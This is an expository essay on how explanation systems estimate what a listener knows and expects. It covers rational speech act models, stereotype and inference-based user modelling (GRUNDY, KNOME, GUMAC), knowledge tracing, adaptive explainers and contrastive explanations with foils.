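P_speaker(*m* | *w*) ∝ exp(*β* × [*U*(*m*, *w*) − Cost(*m*)])

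The larger *β* is, the more reliably she chooses the best message. The model uses a similar formula, with its own *β*, for the listener's choice of action.

The *pragmatic listener* knows that the speaker reasons like this. He considers how likely she would have been to choose this message in each world:

P_pragmatic(*w* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*w*) × P_speaker(*m* | *w*)

The goodness of an explanation is the reward this listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward he could have expected without it. Even a true explanation scores zero if it doesn't improve his decisions, and less than zero if it makes them worse. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar standard to route directions, which are good if they help the listener make the right decisions on the way.

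### Five ways to have a tan

In Harding and colleagues' main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks why. She could have got it by being in Rome while it was sunny, or from a tanning salon. Bob knows these are the possible causes and can see that she is tanned. That leaves five possible worlds, each a different combination of whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, and whether she went to a salon.

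| World | In Rome? | Sunny in Rome? | Tanning salon? | Was being in Rome a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No |

In world 2, Alice would have tanned even without the trip, but Harding and colleagues count both causes when either would have been enough.

"Because I was in Rome" is true only in worlds 1 and 2. When Bob hears it, he learns that it was sunny, although Alice didn't mention the weather. If he initially thought all five worlds were equally likely, his confidence that Rome contributed to the tan rises from 40% to 100%. He still can't tell whether she went to a salon.

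If he already knew about the trip, only worlds 1, 2 and 3 would be possible. The statement "I was in Rome" would then rule out nothing, but "*because* I was in Rome" would rule out world 3, where the salon was responsible, and so tell him that the trip was a cause. He would learn less than if he hadn't known about the trip, since he would already have given Rome a two-in-three chance of being a cause, and Harding and colleagues accept that the answer may be a poor one for him. If he knew instead that it had rained in Rome all week, only worlds 3 and 5 would be possible, and the answer would contradict what he knew.

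In the model, Alice can leave out the sun because Bob can infer it without effort. Harding and colleagues note that if the inference took effort, the longer answer would be better. For the same reason, Walker doubted that speakers should leave out everything a hearer could infer.

### Knowing a fact without knowing its role

Bob can know every relevant fact and still need an explanation. In another example from Harding and colleagues, a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not what causes fires. As far as he can tell, only the thatch may have mattered, or only the drought, or the fire may have needed both, or either may have been enough. EX4 rules out both the thatch and the drought as explanations because Bob already knows about them, so he gets no explanation.

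Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it scores 0 in every case. Keeping it scores −1 if thatch was a cause and +1 if it wasn't. Suppose the fire in fact needed both thatch and drought. Alice can cite the thatch, which rules out "drought alone", or the drought, which rules out "thatch alone". If Bob thought the four possibilities were equally likely before Alice answered, the two answers are equally informative.

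They are not equally useful. If Bob takes Alice literally and his *β* is 1, the formulas give him a 62% chance of replacing the roof before he hears anything. This rises to 73% if she cites the thatch and falls to 58% if she cites the drought. The drought answer is true, but it makes him slightly more likely to keep a dangerous roof. (A perfectly rational Bob would replace it in all three cases, because the odds favour that from the start, so this result depends on his sometimes choosing badly.)

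The preference for unknown causes comes from the same calculation. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is just as likely to be deciding whether to move somewhere without droughts as whether to replace his roof, and the payoffs of the two decisions mirror each other. Thatch and drought are then equally good answers. But if Bob already knows that drought was a cause, hearing it again improves neither decision, while hearing about the thatch still raises his chance of replacing the roof from 58% to 73%, so Alice should cite the thatch. She prefers unknown causes only because repeating a known one usually won't help Bob, not because the model has a rule requiring it.

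In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard consider a possible defence of EX4. "It had a thatched roof" gives Bob new causal information, that thatch helps fires spread, and perhaps this information is the real explanation. That seems right, but a user model that records only which facts a user knows would mark the thatch as known and leave it out, along with the applicant's store card. The model also needs to record, for each fact, whether the user knows what it caused.

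Even a known cause can be worth citing. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie and finds Charlie cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether to apologise for that too. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only one cause. She says, "Because you were late." If Bob is a literal listener, he learns nothing, because her answer is true whether or not the birthday mattered. If he is a pragmatic listener, he reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, and he apologises only for being late. Harding and colleagues admit that the time limit is contrived, but they argue that speakers always have to choose because no real explanation can list every cause.

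An explanation can also leave out what the listener only suspects. In another case, Bob's two roommates, Charlie and Dana, have both drunk his milk. If Bob has no idea who did it, naming both is more useful than naming one, and may be worth the extra words. But if everyone knows that Dana usually takes his milk and Charlie rarely does, Alice can say only that Charlie took some. Bob already assumes that Dana did, so he will speak to both of them.

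Often the speaker can't tell what decision the listener faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues substitute what they call a manipulation game, in which the listener chooses one variable to change and is scored on how often changing it would alter the outcome across the situations that might arise. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs, there is a drought 60% of the time, and a fire needs both. Changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, or 60% of the time, while changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, or 10% of the time. The speaker should therefore cite the thatch, the more unusual cause. If either cause is enough for a fire, the figures become 40% for the roof and 90% for the weather, so she should cite the drought.

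Experiments have found both preferences in people. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) then varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions. As the paper's model predicted, people chose explanations that point the listener to the best action. This supports the claim that people try to be useful when they explain, at least when they know the listener's goal.

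### A penalty for redundancy

*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the rational speech act framework, but builds the preference for new information into the model. The explainer, Alice, does not know what the listener, Bob, believes, so she infers it from what he asks about. Bob usually asks "why?" about events that his mental model made improbable, so both his question and the earlier events he didn't ask about are evidence of what that model contains. Alice then chooses statements that correct his mental model, so that he finds both the present event and later ones less surprising.

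She also weighs two costs, one that grows with the number of statements and a "social cost" for each statement Bob already knows to be true, because he might feel embarrassed or decide that she has misjudged him. Chandra and colleagues mention "man-splaining" as an example of how badly people can take being told what they already know.

To test the model, Chandra and colleagues recruited 100 people and showed them a map of a small town. Alice is leading Bob to a shop to buy him a snack, and any of four complications may affect her route: Main Street may be closed, one of the two shops may be closed, she may need cash, or the bank workers may be on strike. On the way, Bob asks why they are going in that direction. Participants ticked the statements that Alice should answer with, or none. The researchers compared the answers for 15 scenarios with those of the full model and four altered versions.

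| Version of the model | Fit to people's choices (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but one more layer of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

In one scenario, Alice makes a detour because she needs cash, and people almost always had her give only that reason. Without the social cost, the model gave some weight to her adding that Main Street was open. Chandra and colleagues contrast these short explanations with descriptions of objects, where people often say more than they need to, as participants in the apple-and-towel experiment did.

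The drop from 0.88 to 0.51 is good evidence that people avoid redundant statements in explanations more than their length would justify. It doesn't show that politeness is the reason, since the experiment did not vary how rude a redundant statement would seem. Harding and colleagues could argue instead that if Main Street's being open was not a cause of the detour, then "because Main Street is open" is false, and Alice needs no penalty to avoid it. Neither team tested one account against the other.

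Inferring Bob's beliefs from his behaviour improved the fit only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88. This may be because Bob usually expected nothing unusual, so the simpler version, which assumed this, already worked well. The simpler version did worse in a scenario where Bob had watched Alice take an unexpected step east and hadn't asked about it. His not asking suggested that he knew the western shop was closed, and people preferred to have Alice tell him that she didn't need cash. The simpler version rated that statement and telling him about the closed shop equally.

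Explainers may also consider the listener's feelings. In *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), participants played a doctor giving an explanation, and some of them seemed to consider whether the listener would feel regret. For that group, a model that included regret had an r² of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for one that didn't. An explainer like this might leave out a cause the listener doesn't know about because she would blame herself for it.

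### What the speaker has to know

All of these theories require someone to know what the listener believes. In Harding and colleagues' theory, the speaker knows every world Bob considers possible and how probable he thinks each one is. If she is unsure of his goals, she needs either a weighted list of decisions he might face or the manipulation game as a substitute. She also knows exactly what happened and never has aims of her own. Chajewska and Halpern assumed that the user knows whatever the system knows, which they called "admittedly unrealistic". In Chandra and colleagues' theory, Alice does have to estimate Bob's beliefs, but she chooses from only 16 possible mental models, one for each combination of the four complications. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that, with real people, adapting a message depends on the speaker's estimate of what the listener knows.

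Harding and colleagues also assume that Bob is never certain of something false. He considers every world consistent with what he knows, and these always include the real one. The loan applicant, however, is wrongly certain that a store card is not a loan. If she gives the real world a probability of zero, no explanation can change her mind, because the update multiplies that prior and the result is still zero. The model of Chandra and colleagues handles her case better, because a statement replaces any belief it contradicts. But it makes correction too easy, since Bob accepts whatever Alice tells him.

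Listeners in these models also draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, one of the assumptions behind Walker's redundancy constraint. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a real listener could know the rules of chess and still need to be told why an expert gave up her queen for a pawn.

Mathematics is an extreme case, because a listener who draws every logical conclusion already knows all of it. For example, one explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares (62² + 23²) is that it is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. To model a listener who doesn't already know this, Halpern has to add "impossible" worlds in which 4373 is not prime.

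Finally, every world in Harding and colleagues' model contains the same variables, so Bob may not know whether Alice went to a tanning salon, but he must already have considered the possibility. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something the listener had never considered, and they leave this for a later version. The model can't represent someone who asks about *Challenger* without knowing that the rocket had rubber seals.

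## How can a system estimate what a user knows?

Formal theories of explanation mostly take the listener's beliefs as given, but a program has to estimate them. It can ask users what they know or test them. It can also guess from the groups they belong to, or infer what they know from how they talk and answer questions. Once the explanation starts, it can also watch how they react.

### Asking and testing

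Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, gives two reasons why asking people about themselves is of limited use to a program. Finding out everything it needs could take many questions, and people may be unable or unwilling to answer accurately. Rich cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson which suggest that people report inaccurately on their own thinking, and McGuire and Padawer-Singer's finding that people describing themselves tend to mention whatever sets them apart from their group. Someone who knows a little about mortgages might therefore say so among students but not among bankers.

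False beliefs are even harder to ask about. A student can't report which of his beliefs are wrong, because he thinks they are right. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) makes the same objection to UMFE, an earlier program that asked users what they knew about its subject. If the bank asked the refused loan applicant whether she knew what counts as a loan, she would say yes even if she was mistaken.

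A test question, such as "Is a store card a loan?", could reveal her mistake, but it would also hint at the answer, since she would wonder why the bank had asked. Thorough tests are also slow. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) used 32 items to measure what people had understood about a single board game. A bank could reasonably ask one or two questions about facts its explanation depends on, but few applicants would sit through a quiz on lending.

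### Guessing from a group

People often infer a stranger's characteristics from the sort of person he seems to be. Rich calls a cluster of characteristics that tend to go together a stereotype. Her example is a judge, whom people assume to be over forty, well educated and fairly affluent until they learn otherwise. When a program detects a sign that a user belongs to a group, it can likewise provisionally assume everything that group's stereotype predicts.

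Rich used stereotypes in GRUNDY, a program that recommended novels as a librarian would. Each stereotype gives values for several characteristics, many of them on a scale from −5 to 5, and attaches a confidence rating between 0 and 1000 to each value. Triggers activate the stereotypes. For example, the name "John" activates the one for men. A user who says he doesn't watch television activates one for people who are likely to be educated and serious, although Rich points out that he may just not be able to afford a set.

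When stereotypes give different numerical values, GRUNDY averages them, weighted by confidence. For a user who had called herself a feminist and an intellectual, it combined the stereotypes for feminists, intellectuals and women. Because these gave conflicting values for how religious she was, GRUNDY's estimate of −3 had a confidence of only 423. It also recorded which stereotypes the value came from, because a program that has to revise its guesses needs a record of the reasons for them.

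In Rich's sample session, a man called John Greene describes himself with words including "humorous", "eccentric" and "jewish". GRUNDY guesses from "jewish" that he is politically liberal and interested in religion, and it suggests a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. The novel doesn't appeal to him, so GRUNDY asks about its reasons for suggesting it, one at a time, until he says that he isn't interested in the relationship of man to God. GRUNDY changes that value in its model of him and continues to use the rest.

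Some of these triggers would be hard to defend today, and a taste in novels is not knowledge, but the same method works if a stereotype predicts which facts a user has learned. Rich (1979), in *Building and Exploiting User Models*, reported that stereotypes, though imperfect, contributed significantly to GRUNDY's ability to build useful models. She also noticed that GRUNDY's early guesses had more influence than later ones, even though it gave them no formal priority, because they affected what it asked and observed next.

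Kass and Finin thought that writing the stereotypes could take longer than building the system's knowledge of its subject. In the 1980s, David Chin found a way to reduce this work for the UNIX Consultant, a Berkeley program that answered questions about the UNIX operating system. His model, KNOME, graded users by expertise, from novice to expert, and graded facts about UNIX by difficulty. It estimated whether a user knew a command by comparing the two grades. For four types of user and 500 commands, judging each combination separately would take 2,000 decisions, while Chin's approach takes 500 difficulty labels and a table with one row for each type of user.

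The grades also let a program estimate what a user knows from a single remark. A user who correctly mentions a difficult command is probably not a beginner, so he probably knows the easy commands too. The UNIX Consultant used these estimates to leave things the user already knew out of its answers.

One scale of expertise can't describe everyone, though. Paris (1984), in *Determining The Level of Expertise of a User*, planned for several types of people who might search a patent database. An inventor knows his own field but may never have done a patent search, whereas a patent lawyer knows how to search but may not understand the device. Similarly, a system could correctly grade the loan officer who has just taken on the applicant's case as an expert on lending. But if it used that grade to decide what he knows about her debts, it would leave out the line he needs.

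### Drawing conclusions from what the user says

Paris wanted to judge users' expertise from their questions. She was working on RESEARCHER, a program at Columbia University that read patent abstracts and arranged the information from them in a tree. Features shared by a whole class of devices went near the top, and details of a particular device went near the bottom. A user who asks how "the 3 spaced bearings" of a disc drive's head assembly connect with the tracks has mentioned a detail near the bottom of the tree, which suggests that he knows the subject.

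A user can mention a part without knowing about it. Someone who asks "What is a bearing?" doesn't know what the word means, and someone who asks which filters have flying heads has misused a term, since filters can't have them. Paris also limited how far each inference could spread. A question about bearings counts as evidence of expertise in nearby parts of the tree, an area she called the "radius of expertise", so expertise in disc drives doesn't automatically imply expertise in the computers that contain them. When she described this design, she was only beginning to build it into the program.

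Kass and Finin went further with GUMAC, which infers individual beliefs from a conversation between a user and an advisory system. They worked out its rules after studying transcripts of a radio programme on which callers asked an expert about their money. Several of the rules turn Grice's maxims around. If cooperative speakers say what they believe and keep to what is relevant, then a listener can work back from what they say to what they believe. Three of the rules are, in words:

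- Direct statement: if the user tells the system something, she believes it and has some knowledge of the concepts in it.
- Relevancy: if the system is trying to find something out and the user responds with a fact, she believes that the fact helps to establish it.
- Concept generalisation: if the user knows several concepts, and the system classes all of them as kinds of some broader thing, she knows the broader concept and knows that they are kinds of it.

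The relevancy rule can detect false beliefs as well as knowledge. If the system asks for a user's yearly income and he mentions his property tax, GUMAC records that he thinks property tax is needed to work out income, which contradicts the system's domain knowledge.

Kass and Finin illustrate the rules with two users of an investment advice system, who have the same finances and $10,000 each to invest. The first describes his holdings in detail, including a $10,000 Treasury bill at 7½% interest and 200 shares of AT&T. The system uses the direct statement rule to infer that he knows what Treasury bills and interest rates are. He also mentions a savings account, a checking account and a certificate of deposit, so the system uses the generalisation rule to infer that he knows about bank securities in general. When asked for his yearly income, he gives his salary of $35,000, his wife's $15,000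 and $5,000 from investments, and the system uses the relevancy rule to infer that he knows all three count.

The second user answers the same question with "I earn $35,000." The system then has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works, how much she earns, and whether he has any dependents. GUMAC also has a rule for this case, based on the maxim of quantity. A user who leaves out a fact the system needs may not know what it is trying to find out, may not see that the fact is relevant, may think the system can do without it, or may not believe he can supply it.

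The system recommends growth stocks to both men for the same reasons. The explanation Kass and Finin wrote for the experienced investor leaves out how the system worked out his need for income, his need for ready cash and the risk he can accept. It covers only why the system chose stocks over other investments. He hasn't used the term "debt securities", so Kass and Finin introduce it with examples he knows, such as Treasury bills. The novice's explanation starts with how the system worked out his need for income. He has no dependents or large loans, so he has few obligations, and his household's income more than covers them. His new investment therefore doesn't need to pay him regularly.

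These two explanations show what a system could do with the model, but GUMAC could not generate them, and Kass and Finin don't report trying them on anyone. They also translated the users' sentences into logic by hand. A language model could now do that, and could also guess directly what the user knows.

Some of the inferences are also weaker than they look. The novice was asked for his yearly income and gave it. He may know that his wife's salary matters and have been waiting for the next question. The generalisation rule would lead to a worse mistake with the loan applicant. Suppose she writes that she has a car loan, a student loan and a store card. She knows what each of them is, and the bank classes all three as loans, so the system would use the rule to conclude that she knows a store card is a loan, when she actually thinks it isn't. Kass and Finin treat such conclusions as defaults,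 which the system should drop when it finds contrary evidence, but until then it would leave the fact out of its explanation.

### Updating on right and wrong answers

Kass and Finin's system can query GUMAC about whether a user believes something and get a yes or a no. A probability is more useful when the evidence is weak. In the 1990s, Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed a method called knowledge tracing for software that taught students to program. For each rule a student has to learn, the software stores the probability that she has learned it and updates that probability after every answer.

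The update allows for slips, where someone who knows the rule answers wrongly, and guesses, where someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. Suppose the bank estimates a 0.40 chance that the applicant knows how many open loans rule out a new one. It asks her for the number and offers five choices. Someone who doesn't know the answer has a 0.20 chance of guessing it, and someone who does has, say, a 0.10 chance of clicking the wrong choice.

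| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the rule (0.40) | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| She doesn't know it (0.60) | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Chance that she knows it, given her answer | 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75 | 0.04 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.08 |

A right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.75, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.08. The wrong answer is stronger evidence because slips are rarer than lucky guesses. A second right answer to a similar question would raise the estimate from 0.75 to 0.93.

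Corbett and Anderson's method also adds a chance that the student learns the rule at each opportunity to use it. An explanation system can treat its own statements the same way. If the applicant answers wrongly, the estimated probability that she knows the rule is 0.08. If the bank then tells her the rule and she has a 60% chance of taking it in, the estimate rises to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.60, or about 0.63. A system that marked every fact as known once it had stated it would be much more confident.

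Standard knowledge tracing has only two states, learned and not learned, so it doesn't distinguish a user who lacks a fact from one who believes the opposite. On a yes-or-no question, someone with no idea whether a store card is a loan has an even chance of guessing right, but the applicant, who is sure it isn't one, will almost always answer wrongly.

### Watching the user during the explanation

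An explainer that talks with its user can start with a poor estimate of what they know and improve it along the way. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that does this while teaching the board game Quarto. The program stores the game's rules and features as a knowledge graph, a network of small facts such as "Quarto has strategy". Each fact has a complexity from 1 to 3, and some have other facts as preconditions. The program also keeps a number for how well the user has understood each fact. Clicking a happy face raises the number for the fact just explained, and clicking an unhappy face lowers it. The user can also type a question, which pauses the explanation.

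The graph represents what the user has understood about Quarto. A second part of the model tracks four features of the user, each with probabilities of being low, medium or high.

| Feature | Main evidence | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in board games generally | How often she reacts positively | Experts get more comparisons with other games |
| Cognitive load, or how stretched her working memory is | Whether she types more slowly and deletes more than she usually does | The higher the load, the less the program says at once |
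| Attentiveness | How often she reacts at all | If it is low, the program expects her to miss things |
| Cooperativeness | How often she types a question | If it is high, the program takes silence as a better sign of understanding |

The features also affect each other. For example, expertise lowers the estimated load, and a user who types a question must have been paying attention. The program updates all four with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which each estimate depends on the previous one and on the latest evidence.

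It then chooses what to say next by simulating possible continuations and comparing how much understanding each should produce. It can give a new fact, go back over one that hasn't sunk in, or answer a question. For a new fact, it also chooses between a plain statement and a comparison with a game such as chess. Let *E* be the user's expertise, from 0 to 1, and *c* the complexity of the fact. The program expects these levels of understanding:

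- after a plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + *E* / 2*c*)
- after a comparison: 0.5 × (1 + *E*² / *c*)

For a simple fact and a user with an expertise of 0.8, the comparison scores 0.82 and the plain statement 0.70. At an expertise of 0.3, the plain statement scores higher, 0.575 to 0.545, and at 0.5 the two are equal. Robrecht and colleagues chose these formulas to express the idea that comparisons help experts and confuse beginners, and they set the constant behind the "2" by hand.

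In a test, the program ran 140 times with each of five simulated partners. Four of them reacted with fixed probabilities throughout.

| Partner | Turns with no reaction | Reactions that were positive | Average estimated expertise | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

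Robrecht and colleagues write that Ron stayed silent 40% of the time, but they list 60% in the program's settings. The program mostly gave Hermione and Ron new facts, while with Harry and Neville it spent more of its turns going back over old ones. The fifth partner, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 turns. When she switched from mostly positive to mostly negative reactions while still responding often, her estimated expertise dropped quickly. When she was inattentive and returned to positive reactions, it rose only slowly because the program had few reactions to use.

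So the program treats partners differently and can revise its estimates of them. The simulation can't show whether those estimates are right, because the partners have no knowledge to estimate. They react at random, and what the program says doesn't affect how likely they are to understand. Ron's case also suggests that the program treats quietness as a sign of inexperience. Robrecht and colleagues meant him to be an expert who loves chess, but because he seldom reacts, his estimated expertise is closer to Neville's than to Hermione's.

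Real users may ask even fewer questions than the simulated partners, which typed questions in 10 to 40% of turns. In earlier studies with a similar program, people did so in no more than about 10% of turns. Robrecht and colleagues call their reliance on simulated users a severe limitation, and the 2026 article reports testing a later version with 199 people.

A program can learn from a smiley face that something went wrong, but not which part of a longer explanation caused the trouble. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, work out what an explainer could conclude if users marked each step. In their logic, an explanation is a tree of statements that leads from starting facts to a conclusion. A user understands it if she can justify every starting fact and every step. Her feedback is a matching tree, with a 1 for each statement she can follow and a 0 for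 each one she can't.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why he should drink more water. It replies that he is sick, that being sick can lead to fluid loss, and that drinking replaces the fluid. He marks these 1, 0 and 0. The chatbot can conclude that he knows he is sick but doesn't see how sickness leads to fluid loss, though it can't tell whether he understands the last step. He may know that people who lose fluid need to drink, and have marked that step 0 only because he got stuck on the one before it.

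The chatbot can now explain the step that failed or find another route to the conclusion. Luo and colleagues have it choose the explanation with the fewest parts the user might not follow and, among those, the one with the fewest steps. Here it leaves out fluid loss and tells him that being sick makes people thirsty, so he should drink.

Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation ends with the user understanding, if the explainer has at least one explanation the user can understand. The proof works by elimination. Every 0 rules out some explanations, there are only finitely many, and truthful feedback never rules out the right one. This assumes that users know which steps they don't understand and say so. The applicant probably would, since she would mark "a store card counts as a loan" as soon as she read it. But she can only mark statements that the bank includes. The explainer cuts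 the parts it is certain the user can justify, and in Luo and colleagues' logic, whatever it is certain of is true. A real system can be certain and wrong, and the user can't mark a fact it has left out.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whatever evidence an estimate comes from, the system still has to decide whether to leave the fact out. Suppose it thinks that the user knows a fact with probability *p*. Let *R* be the cost of repeating something she knows, and *G* the cost of leaving a gap. If the system states the fact, it wastes her attention with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pR*. If it omits the fact, it leaves a gap with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*G*. Omitting is better when

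(1 − *p*)*G* < *pR*, which rearranges to *p* > *G* / (*G* + *R*).

If a gap is four times as bad as a repetition, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. After one correct answer, the probability that the applicant knows the rule is 0.75, so the bank should still tell her the rule. If a repetition counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.75 for stating the rule and 0.25 × 4, or 1, for omitting it. After a second correct answer, the probability rises to 0.93, and the bank can leave the rule out.

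Asking that second question just to save her a sentence would rarely be worthwhile, though. With the same chances of a slip and a guess, asking would reduce the expected loss from 0.75 to about 0.28. The question is therefore worth asking only if it bothers her less than half as much as reading something she knows, and a question with five choices probably bothers her more than that. Asking makes more sense when the answer could save her from reading a page.

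Only the ratio of *G* to *R* matters, and it differs from fact to fact. If the applicant doesn't know that a store card counts, she may waste a year paying off the wrong debt, while reading the sentence takes her a few seconds. Corbett and Anderson's tutors usually stopped giving practice on a rule at a probability of 0.95. Using that threshold to decide what to leave out would mean treating a gap as 19 times as bad as a repetition. In Chandra and colleagues' model, listeners mind being told what they know, which would raise *R* and lower the threshold. Walker's reminders would lower *R* and raise the threshold. If repeating a fact helps the user connect it with the conclusion, *R* may be zero or negative, and then no estimate is high enough to justify omitting it.

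The rule applies to each fact separately, so it can make an explanation that omits many facts look safer than it is. If a system leaves out five facts and estimates a 90% chance that the user knows each one, the chance that she knows all five is 59%, assuming that her knowledge of each fact is independent of the others. If she needs all five to follow the explanation, the system should compare that 59% with its threshold.

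### Do systems need detailed user models?

Kass and Finin call individual user models essential for good explanations unless a system's users are much alike in what they know and want. If the investment adviser treated everyone as experienced, novices couldn't follow it. If it treated everyone as a novice, experienced investors would probably understand but might skip most of the text. An explanation written for the average user would often suit neither group. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, also argues that a model of the typical user isn't enough when users vary a lot.

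A system doesn't have to predict the right explanation for each user in advance. Johanna Moore and William Swartout argued in 1989 that researchers had concentrated on user models and neglected the listener's reactions. They thought no model was likely to be complete and correct, so a system that depended on one would fail whenever the model was wrong. Their program, which advised people on improving their code, could use information about the user but was designed to recover from a failed explanation without it. It kept the plan behind each explanation, including its assumptions about what the user knew. If the user asked a follow-up question or just typed "Huh?", the program could use the plan to try another approach.

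In the 1980s, Karen Sparck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, questioned whether a system could collect enough evidence for a detailed model of a user's beliefs, whether it could check that model, and whether it needed one. But she saw a use for other kinds of information about users. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, cite her view that expert systems would need to know people's goals once they began to converse naturally with them.

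The two positions are closer than they sound. Kass and Finin suggest giving a novice the explanation in pieces and checking at each step that he understands, much as Moore and Swartout wanted. Kass and Finin also admitted in 1988 that nobody had an objective way to tell which of two explanations was better, so they could hardly have shown that user models were essential.

Follow-up questions make gaps in an explanation less harmful. If the user can repair a gap by typing one question, *G* may be no larger than *R*, and the omission rule's threshold falls to 0.50. The system can then leave out anything the user probably knows, and it may need only a rough stereotype of the user.

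This works only if users notice what they are missing and ask about it. The applicant with the store card might, but the one who expected a refusal because of her age would not. Studies of the Quarto explainer also suggest that people ask a program few questions even when it invites them. For users who don't ask, *G* stays high however well the system answers.

The bank can't answer a reader's questions within a letter, so it has to predict what she knows. It only needs to estimate whether she knows each of the few facts that explain the refusal, which doesn't require a detailed model of her. If it has no good evidence about whether she knows one of these facts, it can include that fact.

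## How can a system tell what a user expects?

Two people who know the same facts can predict different outcomes because they weigh the facts differently. Suppose three loan applicants each have a good salary and three open loans, and none of them knows that the bank refuses anyone with three open loans. One thinks salary matters most and expects the full amount. Another thinks her debts will worry the bank and expects an offer of half. The third thinks her debts rule her out and expects a refusal. A user model that recorded only what they know would be the same for all three.

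Suppose a bank refuses several loan applicants under the same rule. An applicant who relied on her salary needs to hear that it can't offset the rule. One who hoped for half the amount needs to hear that the rule covers loans of any size. One who expected a refusal may not ask for an explanation. To tell these applicants apart, the bank has to estimate what each one expected. Gärdenfors's measure of surprise presupposes such an estimate.

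### Why P rather than Q?

According to Hilton, every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Suppose someone asks why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If she means "rather than defeat Japan by conventional means", the answer is the bombing's defenders' claim that taking the Pacific islands one by one would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. If she means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that in 1945 the Americans didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

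*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two types of question. In the first, the foil is something that might have happened instead. In the second, the asker compares two situations that turned out differently, as when a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her but lent to her sister.

Once an explainer knows the foil, she can leave out whatever is the same in both cases. The United States would not have bombed Japan if the two countries had been at peace, but the war doesn't explain why it chose that weapon over a conventional campaign, because they would have been at war either way. The explainer can leave the war out even if the listener has never heard of it. Miller adds, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the cases.

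*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one action that needs different explanations for different users. A household robot has helped bake a large iced birthday cake. The cake must stay cool until the evening but is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio. The robot's owner asks why.

| What the owner thinks | Where she expected the cake | What the robot should say |
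|---|---|---|
| The cake fits in the fridge | The fridge | It is too big for the fridge |
| The hallway is as cool as the patio | The hallway | The patio is much cooler today |
| Nobody should keep a cake outdoors | Anywhere indoors | It assumed that outdoors was acceptable, so she can correct it |

"The cake needs to stay cool" is true and would help none of these owners.

### Finding the foil

Users sometimes state the foil themselves. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) classed 89.9% of users' questions about computer-generated plans as contrastive why-questions, and a significant proportion included the action the user had expected instead. When users don't state the foil, the type of surprise narrows the possibilities. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes three confusing cases in systems that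 run on if-then rules: the system did something else, did nothing, or reported an error. In all three, the foil is the action the user expected, which the system still has to identify.

Wording and emphasis also provide clues. "Why did you choose chemistry?" could be asking why the person chose chemistry rather than another subject, or why she rather than someone else chose it. "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" contrasts her with other people. A speaker can make the same contrast by stressing "you", but that stress is lost when the question is typed. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) found that people infer an unstated foil by considering what the asker probably expected before the outcome. Language models did not reproduce this pattern. They differed from one another, and the foils they chose did not consistently match their own judgments of what the asker had expected. The paper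 suggests that chatbot users may, for now, need to state the foil.

A chatbot can learn more about what a user expects from their follow-up messages. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 34,876 expectations from follow-up messages in 12,000 real conversations, an average of 2.91 per conversation. By "expectation" they mean what the user hoped the reply would contain, not an outcome the user predicted. They tested GPT-4o and five much smaller models, and even with ten guesses, the best could anticipate only a limited share of these expectations from the opening message. Current models may do better.

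A system can also ask the user to make her own prediction before it shows its answer. This reveals the foil exactly, but it takes time and people tend to dislike it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether a guessed foil would be good enough. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility.

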